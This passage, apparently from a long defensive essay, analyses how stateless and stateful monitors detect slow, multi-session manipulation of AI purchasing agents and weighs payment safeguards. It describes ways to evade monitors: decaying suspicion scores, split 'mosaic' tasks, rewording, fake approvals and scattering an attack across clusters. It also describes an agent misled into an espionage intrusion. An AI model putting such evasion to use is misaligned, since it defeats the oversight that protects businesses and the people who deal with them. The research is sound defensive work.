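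If attackers and honest people produce each $x$ equally often, the two sums are equal and $D=F$. A check that flags 30% of attacks then also flags 30% of honest requests, and one that flags every attack also flags every honest request. A more capable model can use a different $a(x)$, but $D$ still equals $F$ because the same $a(x)$ appears in both sums.

Real emails from the two groups won't match perfectly. The total variation distance measures how far apart they are:

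$$d=\tfrac12\sum_x\bigl|P(x\mid\text{attack})-P(x\mid\text{honest})\bigr|.$$

Because $a(x)$ lies between 0 and 1, $D-F$ can't exceed $d$. If $d$ is 0.05, a check that catches 90% of attacks must also flag at least 85% of honest requests. The attacker can lower $d$ somewhat by copying the wording of a genuine letter. He may find it harder to hide an unfamiliar sending address or an account in an unexpected country, and a check that sees those details can do better.

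*Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for a defender without memory. It defines an "ambiguous fragment" as a request that looks harmless by itself and is useful to grant in one context, but completes an attack in another. If the defender grants it with probability $p$, an attacker who sets up the bad context succeeds with probability at least $p$. The defender can rule out failure only by setting $p=0$, which bans the request for honest people too.

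### From one email to six weeks

The owner also wants to know whether the check would raise an alarm at any point during the six weeks. The chance of that can differ between attackers and honest suppliers even if the alarm rate on each message is the same. Suppose the check flags 10% of first emails and 10% of second emails from each group. If the attackers' alarms occur independently, 19% of attackers set off at least one. If the honest suppliers' alarms always come in pairs, perhaps because a few suppliers write oddly, only 10% of honest suppliers do. Counting anyone who ever triggers an alarm would then separate the groups slightly.

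Wu and colleagues rule this out with a stronger assumption. They consider an agent that works through $N$ rounds of tasks. In round $i$, a monitor sees $V_i$, which includes the incoming request, the agent's actions and any memories supplied to the monitor. The monitor keeps no notes of its own between rounds. The attacker delivers the parts of an unauthorised capability over two or more rounds, and the capability exists only once all the parts are in the agent's stored state. If the whole sequence $V_1,\dots,V_N$ has the same joint distribution under attack and under matched honest use, then

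$$P(\text{at least one alarm}\mid\text{attack})=P(\text{at least one alarm}\mid\text{honest}).$$

A monitor that catches 95% of these attacks must therefore also flag 95% of the matching honest sequences. This is true however capable the monitor is, and whether or not the rounds are independent.

The second part of the proposition is that if some other record always differs between the attack and the honest sequence, and a known test can detect the difference, then a monitor that applies the test catches every attack with no false alarms. This is close to true by definition, but it suggests where an owner should look. The supplier's answer to a phone call could be such a record, though a second copy of Holm's emails couldn't.

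The proposition doesn't prove that a monitor with memory beats one without. A monitor whose notes are cleared after each round may still be able to tell the two sequences apart, because the agent may recall earlier material that reveals the attack. If the sequences do look alike, keeping notes doesn't help, because the stored copies will look alike too. The result also covers only detection, and an alarm raised after the payment has been made is too late to stop it.

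If the monitor sees only Holm's emails, he comes close to meeting the assumption, because an honest supplier could have sent the same ones. Even an owner who kept every email would need other evidence to tell Holm from an honest supplier.

Wu and colleagues tested five kinds of attack that used no suspicious wording. For most of them, a monitor could recognise the violation only by combining records from several rounds, such as an earlier rejection and the date of an authorisation. The attacks succeeded in 97.6% of 1,000 episodes when the agent had no defence, and at the same rate when it had a four-layer defence that reset after each task. Wu and colleagues designed the attacks to leave this defence nothing to react to, so the result confirms that such attacks can exist but not that they are common. The researchers also don't claim that these attacks meet the proposition's assumption.

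### When the harm lies in the sum

Holm could also split the request for the change across sessions. In one session he might ask the agent to store a second account for the supplier as a spare, and in another to agree on when to use it. Honest suppliers have reasons to ask for both, and neither request moves any money, so passing each one is correct when a check sees only that message. Together, though, the two requests can send a later payment to Holm's account.

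*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents a benchmark of 253 harmful office tasks that an attacker can divide this way, including financial crime and tampering with audit records. A language model split each task into about six parts. The researchers showed each part by itself to three guard models, language models trained to recognise unsafe content. The guards labelled about 97% of the parts harmless, which was mostly correct because the researchers wanted parts that were harmless alone. The agents they tested often refused the complete tasks but refused the parts much less often.

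If the other 3% of labels fell at random, about 17% of six-part tasks would still set off at least one alarm. Honest projects made of similar steps would presumably set off about as many, so the alarms wouldn't identify the attackers. The attacker here is the agent's own user, as in Jiang and colleagues' tests of split tasks, but a filter that sees one step at a time has the same problem with Holm.

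### What three content filters looked for

Gressel and colleagues tested commercial filters on the trust-building part of a romance-baiting scam. They used GPT-4.1 to write 250 dialogues, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. The dialogues contained flattery, invented life stories, hints of wealth and plans for a shared future, but stopped before the financial exploitation. Three human experts reviewed 40% of them for realism.

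The researchers gave each turn separately to Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool. If a filter flagged any turn, they counted the whole dialogue as flagged. They ran the same test on two other kinds of scam and on ordinary chats.

| Dialogues (250 of each) | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation tool | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
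| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance-baiting, before any exploitation | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The paper's headline result is that the filters detected 0.0% of the romance-baiting dialogues, although its table shows that they flagged some. The researchers inspected the flagged dialogues and judged every alarm a mistake. For instance, OpenAI's tool classified a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Each dialogue had at least 210 turns, which gave the filters many chances to make such errors. A rate of one false alarm per roughly 1,300 turns would be enough to flag 18.8% of the dialogues.

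Perspective and OpenAI's tool mainly detect toxic or harmful speech, which explains why they also missed the tax scams. Llama Guard has categories that cover some crimes, and it did well when the scammer made threats or pressed for money, but it had no category for a week of friendly messages. A person who read only one of those messages would probably have passed it too.

The test therefore shows that these filters don't detect grooming from single messages. The researchers left out the later request for money, so the test doesn't show whether the filters would miss it. They also tested the filters only on one turn at a time. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) notes that Llama Guard can classify messages within a longer conversation, so the test withheld context that it could have used.

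### How much history does a defender need?

La Malfa and colleagues prove that showing the check a fixed number of earlier messages as well is not enough in general. They call an attack made of harmless pieces a mosaic attack, and for any window shorter than the whole interaction, they construct a mosaic attack whose decisive piece falls outside the window. If a check reads the last 20 emails, Holm can keep writing until the email that matters is no longer among them. A longer window would still stop attackers who are less patient or don't know how long it is.

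Instead of keeping every word, the defender can maintain what La Malfa and colleagues call a watchman, a compact record that it updates after each message. If $m$ pieces matter, the record may have to distinguish all $2^m$ combinations of pieces seen so far, but this takes only $m$ bits, one for each piece. For example, 20 bits are enough to distinguish the more than one million combinations of 20 pieces. Some attacks require an even smaller record. When a scammer posing as the owner's mother got GLM-5 to make six payments, a running total would have held most of the information that a check on each payment lacked.

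Working out which combinations are dangerous is harder. If the defender can only submit combinations to a judge that answers yes or no, and knows nothing else about what makes one harmful, it might have to try all $2^N$ combinations of $N$ stored items. The problem is easy if adding an item can never make a dangerous combination safe, because the defender can then submit everything at once. Many real cases probably have some structure like this.

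A watchman will also make mistakes. If it misses an unsafe request with probability at most $\delta$, the chance of a failure over $N$ turns is at most $N\delta$. A miss rate of 0.1% would allow a failure in at most 3% of 30-turn attacks. But $\delta$ must be the miss rate for the worst possible history, not the average on a benchmark, because an attacker can search for a rare history that the watchman gets wrong.

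The theory requires that each honest request worth granting would be harmless to grant, even if the sender were an attacker, given the history that came before it. Requests that are dangerous only in combination can meet this condition, because the record shows whether the other pieces are in place. A request to change bank details that relies on Holm's job title doesn't meet it, because an impostor and a real finance director can have the same history.

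La Malfa and colleagues also trained language models to attack and defend in short conversations. After training, the success rate of mosaic attacks in held-out cases fell from 63.0% to 48.5% against Google's Gemma 4 and from 17.0% to 7.7% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6. The trained Gemma refused 5.8% of harmless requests, while the original refused none. Each attack took place within a single conversation, so the models often failed to connect the pieces even when the earlier ones were available to them.

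### Does a small miss rate add up?

Some attacks contain a sign that a per-turn check usually recognises but occasionally misses. An attacker who can keep trying then has an advantage. If the check misses each attempt with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance that it misses at least one of 14 is

$$1-0.95^{14}\approx51\%.$$

Wu and colleagues use this example to show how a defence that stops 95% of single tries can still fail more often than not over repeated tries, but they warn that the result depends heavily on the tries being independent. Each row of the table has the same average miss rate, 5% per try.

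| How the misses occur | Attacks that get through at least once in 14 tries |
|---|---|
| The same 5% of attacks get through every time, and the rest never do | 5% |
| Half of attacks have a 10% chance on each try, and the rest have none | 39% |
| Every attack has a 5% chance on each try | 51% |
| A different 5% of attacks get through on each try | 70% |

A fixed rule belongs in the first row because if it blocks a message once, it will block that message however often the attacker resends it. A language model may be less consistent because it usually chooses its words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating an unchanged request could turn a refusal into a harmful answer. The apparent success rate was 100% when every answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 50% when another model judged the content of the answers.

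Mixed difficulty, as in the second row, seems common. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a strong prompt injection got past that older model 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If each attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how such a shortfall can arise. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as attempts increase. The average over many prompts can shrink much more slowly, because the most resistant prompts make up a growing share of those on which every attempt has failed.

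An attacker who learns from each failure can succeed more often than one who makes the same number of independent attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested prompt injections against agents that browse the web. The original injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of 1,024 tasks. When the attacker could revise the text over up to 64 attempts, the rate rose to 65.23%. At the original rate, 64 independent attempts would have succeeded at least once on about 27% of tasks. A low miss rate on fixed attacks is therefore poor evidence of how often an attacker who adapts will fail.

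Wu and colleagues show that even if the rounds aren't independent, the attacker's chance of success is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$, as long as his chance in each round is at least $\varepsilon$, whatever has happened before, and nothing stops him from continuing. Their own experiment suggests that these conditions don't always hold. In a separate set of attacks, which did contain visible signs, the defence that reset after each task failed in 2.9% of five-round episodes and 6.2% of both ten-round and twenty-round episodes. At the five-round rate, it would have failed in about 11% of twenty-round episodes.

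Holm's weeks of honest dealings contain nothing for a check to miss, and he makes his exploitation request only once, so compounding isn't the main reason his patience works. Compounding matters more if he comes back after a refusal or tries the same approach on many companies.

### When guarantees for single turns add up

Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, ask when a guarantee about each turn extends to the whole conversation. If a conversation in any safe state has a probability of at least $p$ of staying safe through the next turn, whatever allowed message the attacker sends, then it has a probability of at least $p^k$ of staying safe for $k$ turns. With $p$ at 0.95, the guarantee is about 60% for ten turns, 36% for 20 and 8% for 50. A 90% guarantee over 30 turns requires a $p$ of about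 0.9965.

The condition must hold "from every safe state", so a success rate measured on opening messages doesn't meet it, because a model may be easier to persuade later. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested three models as agents that operate graphical interfaces, with safety instructions in their prompts. Replacing separate requests with four-turn escalations raised the attack success rate by about 20 points on every model. For Claude it reached 44.2%, higher than the 33.7% for single requests without safety instructions.

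Liu and colleagues try to improve on $p^k$ with a property they call safety persistence. With probability at least $\beta$, each turn leaves the conversation safe and preserves a set fraction of its distance from danger. This gives a guarantee of $\beta^k$, or more simply

$$1-k(1-\beta).$$

With $\beta=0.98$, the conversation stays safe for five turns with probability at least 90%. This simpler formula is convenient, but it doesn't give a stronger guarantee than $p^k$. The paper says it does when $\beta$ is larger than $p$, but every turn that preserves the distance also stays safe, so under its definitions $\beta$ can't be larger than the true worst-case $p$.

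Their other idea is more useful. If most turns are low-risk and a few are dangerous, the guarantee can treat them separately instead of assuming the worst every time. Suppose 30 routine emails are each safe with probability 99.9% and one request to change bank details is safe with probability 70%. The whole sequence is then safe with probability at least

$$0.999^{30}\times0.7\approx68\%.$$

Nearly all the risk comes from the one request about bank details. Perfecting the check on that request would raise the guarantee to 97%, while perfecting the routine checks would raise it only to 70%.

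In tests on older models, the models stayed safe more often than the method guaranteed. For GPT-4o, the method guaranteed safety in 55% of five-turn conversations and 32% of ten-turn ones. Under attacks that escalated gradually, the model stayed safe in 78% and 62%, respectively. The formal guarantee doesn't cover those attacks, because it assumes the attacker only makes a few character changes to a reference message (up to five in the main tests). It doesn't cover Holm either, since he writes his own emails.

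A guarantee against Holm would also require deciding whether an agent that already trusts an impostor is in a safe state. If it is, the worst-case $p$ for the next turn could be close to zero, because the agent may do whatever Holm asks. If it isn't, the guarantee fails as soon as the agent accepts Holm's false job title, and a check on that week's email can't detect when that happens.

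## What do monitors that keep a history catch and miss?

How much a stateful monitor can detect in Holm's six weeks of emails depends on what it keeps from each session, which might be a single score, the complete log or a small selection of messages.

### A running score

The simplest design is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which factories have used since the 1950s to notice when a machine slips slightly out of adjustment. To apply it to an agent, a filter first gives each session with a correspondent a suspicion score $x_n$ between 0 and 1. The monitor subtracts an allowance $k$, which lies between the typical scores of honest and hostile sessions. It then adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero:

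$$S_n=\max(0,\;S_{n-1}+x_n-k).$$

When the total reaches a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose ordinary sessions score 0.1, the allowance is 0.2 and the threshold is 1. Holm has ten sessions in a row that score 0.3, perhaps because he keeps asking who approves payments and when those people are away. A filter that blocks only sessions scoring above 0.8 lets all ten through. But each session adds 0.1 to the running total, which reaches 1 at the tenth session and sets off the alarm.

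The floor at zero limits Holm to nine suspicious sessions before the alarm goes off, however helpful he was beforehand. Without it, 20 ordinary sessions would bring the total down to −2, and he could then have 29.

He can still avoid the alarm by spacing out his questions. If an ordinary session follows each suspicious one, the total alternates between 0.1 and 0. A smaller allowance would catch him, but it would also set off more false alarms for honest people.

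False alarms depend heavily on how often honest people look slightly suspicious. If a random 30% of an honest supplier's sessions score 0.3 and the rest score 0.1, the first false alarm comes after about 20,900 sessions on average, or 80 years at one session per working day. At 40%, it comes after about 800 sessions, so a company in daily contact with 300 such suppliers would get a false alarm roughly every three working days.

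### Drift within one conversation

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* tests a running score on single conversations. It uses the term Conversational Risk Accumulation for conversations that become harmful as a whole even though each exchange looks acceptable. The score combines how far the conversation has moved from its opening topic, how much sensitive information the AI has disclosed, and whether the AI is refusing less often than before.

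The first test used 1,200 simulated conversations with eight user messages each. Half were harmful, and half were harmless conversations on similar topics. A simple weighted average of the three measurements scored 0.598, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When its threshold was set to catch about 90% of the harmful conversations, it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless ones.

The problem was partly that the monitor treated names as sensitive information. It detected more names in harmless conversations about Marie Curie and Alan Turing than in attempts to collect facts about fictional people. Its score on this kind of attack was 0.159, meaning it usually rated the harmless conversation as riskier.

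A small neural network trained on similar measurements did much better. One version scored 0.919 on both the original conversations and a reworded set. GPT-4o mini, which read each complete conversation, scored 1.000, so the text contained evidence that the running score had lost.

The network was much less reliable on unfamiliar attacks. When the researchers left one of five kinds of attack out of its training, it scored an average of 0.647 on the missing kind. It scored only 0.259 when the missing kind was harmful requests split into harmless-looking pieces.

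Choosing the threshold was also difficult. On 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats, another version of the network ranked the conversations well, again scoring 0.919. But with a threshold chosen on simulated conversations, it caught only 21% of the attacks. The paper recommends setting the threshold on ordinary conversations, which is practical because an owner has many of them and few known attacks.

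*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) replaced the single score with 2,048 numbers that a neural network updates after each message. The network learned what to carry forward by training on 437,058 conversations. The researchers, who work at the security company Highflame, tested it on 210 multi-turn attempts to make a chatbot break its rules and 800 harmless conversations.

DeepContext caught 83% of the attacks, after about four turns on average, and 86% of its alarms were correct. This implies it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of the harmless conversations. None of the nine other filters caught more than 61% of the attacks. However, DeepContext was trained partly on other conversations from some of the sources used in the test, which may have given it an advantage.

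Four of the other filters were language models. Three did worse with the full conversation than with only its last five turns, and the fourth did no better. Albrethsen and colleagues think the harmless messages diluted the signs of an attack. These models were fairly small, so stronger ones might handle the extra text better.

The longest attack in the test had 49 turns, all in one conversation. Holm's attack also differs because he isn't trying to get forbidden answers out of a chatbot. If DeepContext did flag him, the clerk couldn't tell from its 2,048 numbers which emails to look at.

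### Reading the whole log or keeping fragments

A monitor can also keep every message and give the complete log to a language model. It puts the messages from all sessions in date order, adds the agent's rules and prompts the model to check whether the messages form an attack. In principle, the model can then detect any connection between Holm's emails.

A third design stores only the 50 most surprising messages so far, and the language model reads only those. In Holm's case, the store might contain his job title, the payment schedule and the new bank details, but not his emails about delivery dates. However, if his remark about his job seemed too ordinary to keep, the model would never read it.

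Azarafrooz compared the two designs in CSTM-Bench, a benchmark released in April 2026, and also tested a judge that processed each session separately and kept no history. All three monitors used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The benchmark has two sets of 54 scenarios. Each set contains 26 attacks, 14 cases of ordinary work and 14 cases of honest work that resembles an attack. To make the second set, Claude Opus 4.7 reworded the sessions that the judge had flagged, with up to six tries to get each one past the judge. The rewording had to keep concrete details such as web addresses and file names. The honest cases are the same in both sets.

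| Monitor | Attacks caught, original wording | Attacks caught, reworded | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, honest work resembling an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading one session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 (21%) | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Whole-log reader | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Fragment store | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 (21%) |

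The judge was bound to do worse on the second set, because the rewriter was trying to get past it. The rewriter never tested its wording on the whole-log reader, yet that monitor also caught far fewer attacks. Many of the reworded sessions described the attacker's steps as authorised work, such as a scheduled test, which both monitors often accepted. Both ran on the same model, so a monitor built on a different model might have been harder to fool.

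The 12 attacks that the judge no longer caught are the best test of whether history helps, since the judge flagged none of their sessions. The whole-log reader caught five of these and the fragment store caught six. The store's lead came mainly from the other 14 attacks, in which the judge still flagged at least one session. The store caught 13 of those, while the whole-log reader caught eight. The store therefore helped mostly by keeping suspicious messages from getting lost among ordinary ones, and was hardly better than the whole-log reader at connecting messages that looked harmless.

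Even the longest log took up less than 15% of the model's context window, so a lack of room didn't cause the whole-log reader to miss attacks.

All three monitors missed five of the reworded attacks. One of these was the benchmark's financial attack, which builds up over several sessions and is probably the closest to Holm's. This result isn't encouraging, though one scenario can't show how often a monitor would miss attacks like his.

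An owner might want to look into some of the alarms that the benchmark counts as mistakes. Half of the honest cases that resemble attacks are runs of approvals followed by one more request, and a long con follows the same pattern. In these cases the agent's rules allow the last request, but the furniture maker's rules might also allow its agent to change bank details. A monitor tuned to ignore this pattern could therefore miss Holm.

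The differences between the monitors are also uncertain because the attack sets are small. Catching 19 of 26 attacks is consistent with a true catch rate of about 54% to 86%, and catching 13 is consistent with about 32% to 68%. On the reworded attacks, the store caught seven that the whole-log reader missed, and the whole-log reader caught one that the store missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

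The conversations were synthetic, every monitor used a Claude model, and Azarafrooz didn't try to improve his first-draft prompts. He says readers should treat the figures as directional. He works at Intrinsec AI, a security company.

### Attacks spread over many accounts

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. According to Azarafrooz, the agent did roughly 80% to 90% of the work in a multi-stage intrusion. Over many sessions, the attackers had led it to treat the work as authorised security testing.

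*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attackers used a separate program to divide the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. One task might map a computer system, and another might check whether some login details worked. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

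The case shows that keeping a history can expose an attack that looks harmless in each session on its own. But the attackers were the agent's own users, not outsiders like Holm. Connecting the evidence later also helps less if the harm happens quickly.

Brown and colleagues built a monitor that joins evidence across user accounts while an attack is still in progress. It handles each request in four steps:

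1. An ordinary filter gives the request a suspicion score.
2. The monitor converts the request and its context into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. It adds the request to the closest group of earlier requests, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
4. If the request looks suspicious, or its group has collected enough moderately suspicious ones, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to refuse the request.

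The last step is expensive, but few requests reach it, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

For the test, the researchers had one AI model split hacking exercises into innocent-looking jobs and give them to separate agents. They mixed the resulting conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones.

| Harmless conversations per hostile one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
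|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary filter | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Monitor with history | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary filter | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Monitor with history | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Keeping a history helped in both cases, but both monitors caught fewer attacks as harmless traffic increased. In real traffic, attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100, so the benefit could be even smaller. Brown and colleagues also found that the monitor with history caught attacks about 30% earlier.

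Six people who knew how the monitor worked then spent two months trying to get past it. They found that renaming files or changing the vocabulary could scatter an attack over several groups, which delayed the alarm. The researchers then had the monitor check a set of related groups instead of only the closest one. Some of the six also tried to deceive the language model with fake approvals and filter results. The monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions in which they did this (82%), so attackers could sometimes deceive the monitor itself.

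A similar system might help against Holm if he is targeting many companies at once. Each company would see only one polite supplier with a new bank account. But a provider that runs purchasing agents for all of them might see twenty supposed finance directors sending similar emails, or several unrelated suppliers giving the same account number. A monitor needs this kind of outside evidence if an honest supplier could have sent the same emails as Holm. Brown and colleagues didn't test this kind of fraud.

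*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for linking one attacker's sessions across agents that share no memory. The method compares the writing style and the order in which each agent used its tools. Given a pair of sessions from the same campaign and a pair of unrelated sessions, it rated the related pair as more similar 82% of the time. Detectors designed to judge one session at a time were close to chance at this task. The attackers were simulated characters with assigned styles, so real attackers may be harder to link, especially if an AI rewrites their messages.

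### What happens when a monitor forgets

Many monitors let old suspicion fade so that one odd session doesn't count against someone forever. Suppose a session raises a correspondent's risk score to 0.9, and the score then shrinks by a fifth after every quiet session. The agent refuses to change bank details unless the score is below 0.3. After $j$ quiet sessions, the score is

$$0.9\times0.8^j,$$

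which gives 0.72, 0.58, 0.46, 0.37 and 0.29. Five quiet sessions are therefore enough to reopen the gate. At one session per working day, that takes a week.

Slower forgetting makes him wait longer. If the score shrinks by 5% per session, he needs 22 quiet sessions, and at 1% he needs 110, or about five months of working days. Either way, the wait is fixed, so an attacker who knows the rate can plan around it. An honest supplier with the same score would have to wait as long.

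Wu and colleagues designed a defence called LoopHarness that stops the score from falling over time once someone has broken a rule. Violations include resubmitting a rejected request without new authorisation, claiming more trust than the channel warrants, and tampering with the agent's stored memory.

They tested this rule with a warning that raised the score to 0.8, followed by one, two or four quiet rounds before the attacker's request. The gate blocked requests while the score was at least 0.5, and a fading score shrank by 30% per round. The table gives the success rate of 200 attacks for each combination.

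| Quiet rounds before the request | Score resets every round | Score fades | Score stays after a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 95.5% | 97.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 0% |

With the fading score, one extra quiet round changed the result from complete protection to almost none.

Across all five kinds of attack without suspicious wording, including this one, LoopHarness reduced the attack success rate from 97.6% to 0.1%. The best of the other defences reduced it only to 88.4%. With LoopHarness, the agent still completed 96.9% of the tasks in matching honest runs. These results show that LoopHarness works against the violations it was built to detect. Each kind of attack targeted a particular part of LoopHarness, and when the researchers removed that part, the attack's success rate was at least 96%. An attacker who finds a violation that LoopHarness doesn't check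 for might succeed much more often.

A patient attacker can also avoid breaking any rules. Even if a monitor gave Holm's request for the payment schedule a score of 0.9, the request would count only as a suspicion, because asking for a document isn't a violation. The score would fade as usual, to about 0.1 after ten quiet sessions, when he asks for the bank change. His helpful emails in between would count as quiet sessions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that risk evidence in LoopHarness also fades if it comes without a violation, and that hiding violations is the attacker's main way around the defence.

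Holm's false job title might count as a violation if the system treated it as a claim to authority and could check it. But he mentioned it only in passing, and an attacker using a real finance director's mailbox would not need to lie about the title.

### The costs of remembering

Even at 1.47%, the lowest refusal rate in the tests by Brown and colleagues, a provider that handles a million honest conversations a day would wrongly refuse 14,700 of them. An owner could have someone review each alarm, which would be less disruptive than refusing the request automatically, but the reviewer may stop paying attention if nearly every alarm is false.

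The designs also differ in how much they reveal about the agent's correspondents. A running score is only a number, though it may still affect how the agent treats someone. The whole-log reader needs every email, including any that mention illness or money trouble. The fragment store keeps less, but it selects the messages that stand out, which may be the ones correspondents would least want a stranger to read out of context.

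A monitor that works across accounts would also require the provider to compare one company's correspondence with another's. The companies might not have agreed to this, and their suppliers probably wouldn't know about it. Privacy law may also limit how long a provider can keep such records. A shorter history protects the privacy of honest correspondents, but it also lets a patient attacker wait until his earlier messages are deleted, so that the monitor can't connect them to later ones.

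A monitor's history can also count against honest people. Testers who attacked Brown and colleagues' monitor found that ambiguous messages could stay in its groups for too long and cause many false alarms. The researchers then made it remove duplicates and show the language model only the most suspicious examples. At the furniture maker, a new employee who takes over the hinge supplier's shared mailbox might inherit the suspicion a predecessor caused.

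LoopHarness makes this problem worse because the score never falls after a violation, which an attacker could exploit by breaking a rule on purpose. When Wu and colleagues simulated this attack, the agent didn't finish the full list of honest tasks in any run. A rival of the hinge supplier could delay the supplier's payments the same way if the monitor attributed forged messages to the supplier.

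LoopHarness, as tested, has no procedure for clearing someone who has come under suspicion. Wu and colleagues suggest adding one that requires proof of authority and covers only a specific matter. For example, the furniture maker could phone the supplier on a number it already had and then clear only the request the supplier confirmed. If the call cleared the whole relationship, an attacker could wait for the supplier to confirm something harmless and then make his own request.

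## What limits the damage when nobody notices the manipulation?

Even if no monitor flags Holm and the agent believes everything he writes, the furniture maker can still avoid a loss, as long as moving money requires more than the agent's belief. Several safeguards restrict what a request can lead to, whether or not the sender is honest.

### Permissions that don't grow with familiarity

The simplest safeguard is a limit that the payment software enforces and Holm's good record can't raise. As in the reputation model, a fixed limit removes the reward for building trust slowly.

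*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) takes the opposite approach and gives each agent that writes to a shared memory a trust score, which rises with good behaviour. When a test agent behaved well and then began adding contradictory content, its score fell by 72%. A falling score helps against an attacker who keeps misbehaving, but Holm needs only one payment, and he would ask for it when his score was highest.

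An attacker can get around a limit on each payment by asking for many small ones. *Combating romance fraud* (2025), from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, reviewed 60 confirmed cases at six banks and payment firms. One victim made 403 payments in a year, averaging about £180 each, and lost over £72,000 without the firm noticing. The agent's owner therefore needs to limit the total that can go to a new account as well as the size of each payment.

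The limit inconveniences long-standing suppliers because it is the same for them as for new ones. The owner can raise it for them, but should base that decision on something like a signed contract rather than the agent's notes.

Payment networks now offer limits of this kind for purchases by agents. Visa's users can preset dollar limits, merchant categories or a prompt for approval, and the settings load into Visa's network, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. Mastercard issues agents tokens with controls on each transaction, and tells retailers the transaction limits and how long a purchase is valid. Even an attacker who has completely convinced the agent can't change a limit that the network enforces. But these controls are for card purchases, so they wouldn't apply to the bank transfer Holm wants.

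A spending limit also doesn't define what the money is for. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) points out that an agent can stay within a card's limit and still exceed its purchasing authority. For example, an agent could spend a $2,000 hinge budget on a laptop.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) ties permission to a particular purchase through mandates, which are signed digital permissions with a narrow scope and an expiry time. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) explains that the merchant signs the checkout and the mandates include a digital fingerprint of it. A payment mandate therefore fails if someone attaches it to a different checkout after approval. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) notes that AP2 gives strong guarantees about what the agent executes but doesn't constrain how it decides. If Holm persuades the agent to choose the wrong purchase and the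 owner signs, every signature will still be valid.

JPMorgan is stricter and blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026). *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that many customers remain wary of giving an agent the final say, so some may not mind approving purchases themselves.

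### Checking through another channel

Before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, sends out a password or gives a correspondent new authority, a clerk can phone the supplier. The number has to come from a record that predates Holm's first email. It shouldn't come from the agent's memory, because attackers try to plant fake support contacts there, according to the security company Forcepoint.

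If the furniture maker has 300 suppliers and 2% of them change banks each year, the check takes six calls a year. Honest suppliers wait a little longer for the change. A patient attacker would try to replace the phone number on file first, perhaps by mentioning a new switchboard in the third week, so a change of phone number needs the same check.

Banks can do another check automatically. Britain's Confirmation of Payee compares the name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account. It started with the largest banks in 2019, and the Payment Systems Regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) directed about 400 firms to offer it. It now covers around 99% of transfers on the country's main instant payment system, according to the technical report for Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026).

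The regulator introduced name checks partly to stop fraudsters from redirecting payments meant for someone else, which is what Holm is trying to do. A check would reveal an account in his own name. But if he opens an account under a different name and says the supplier now trades under it, the names will match. The checks probably do little for romance victims, since they often know whose account they are paying and believe the story about why.

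### When accomplices answer the call

A phone call doesn't protect against fraud if the attacker controls the other end. In the hardest scenarios of the SEA benchmark, accomplices confirmed the scammer's story and agents paid. Holm might also be a real supplier employee who has turned dishonest, and then he could answer the phone himself.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes requiring confirmation from two independent trusted sources, such as an internal registry and a bank. Two people in a supplier's accounts office wouldn't be independent if they worked together, nor would a phone line and a mailbox that the same intruder controlled.

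Let $q$ be the chance that the attacker controls the first source, and $r$ the chance that he also controls the second if he controls the first. If the most he can take is $M$, the owner's expected loss per attempt is at most

$$qrM.$$

Suppose $q$ is 5% and $M$ is $8,000. With one source, the expected loss is at most $400. Adding a second, fully independent source with the same 5% risk lowers that maximum to $20. If an attacker who controls one source has a 40% chance of controlling the other, the maximum is $160.

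Even $20 is more than the $3.60 that 18 good dealings would cost at 20 cents each. An attacker with many targets might keep trying unless getting accomplices and moving the money cost him more than the remaining $16.40. The checks reduce the owner's losses much more reliably than they discourage attempts.

### Delays and notices

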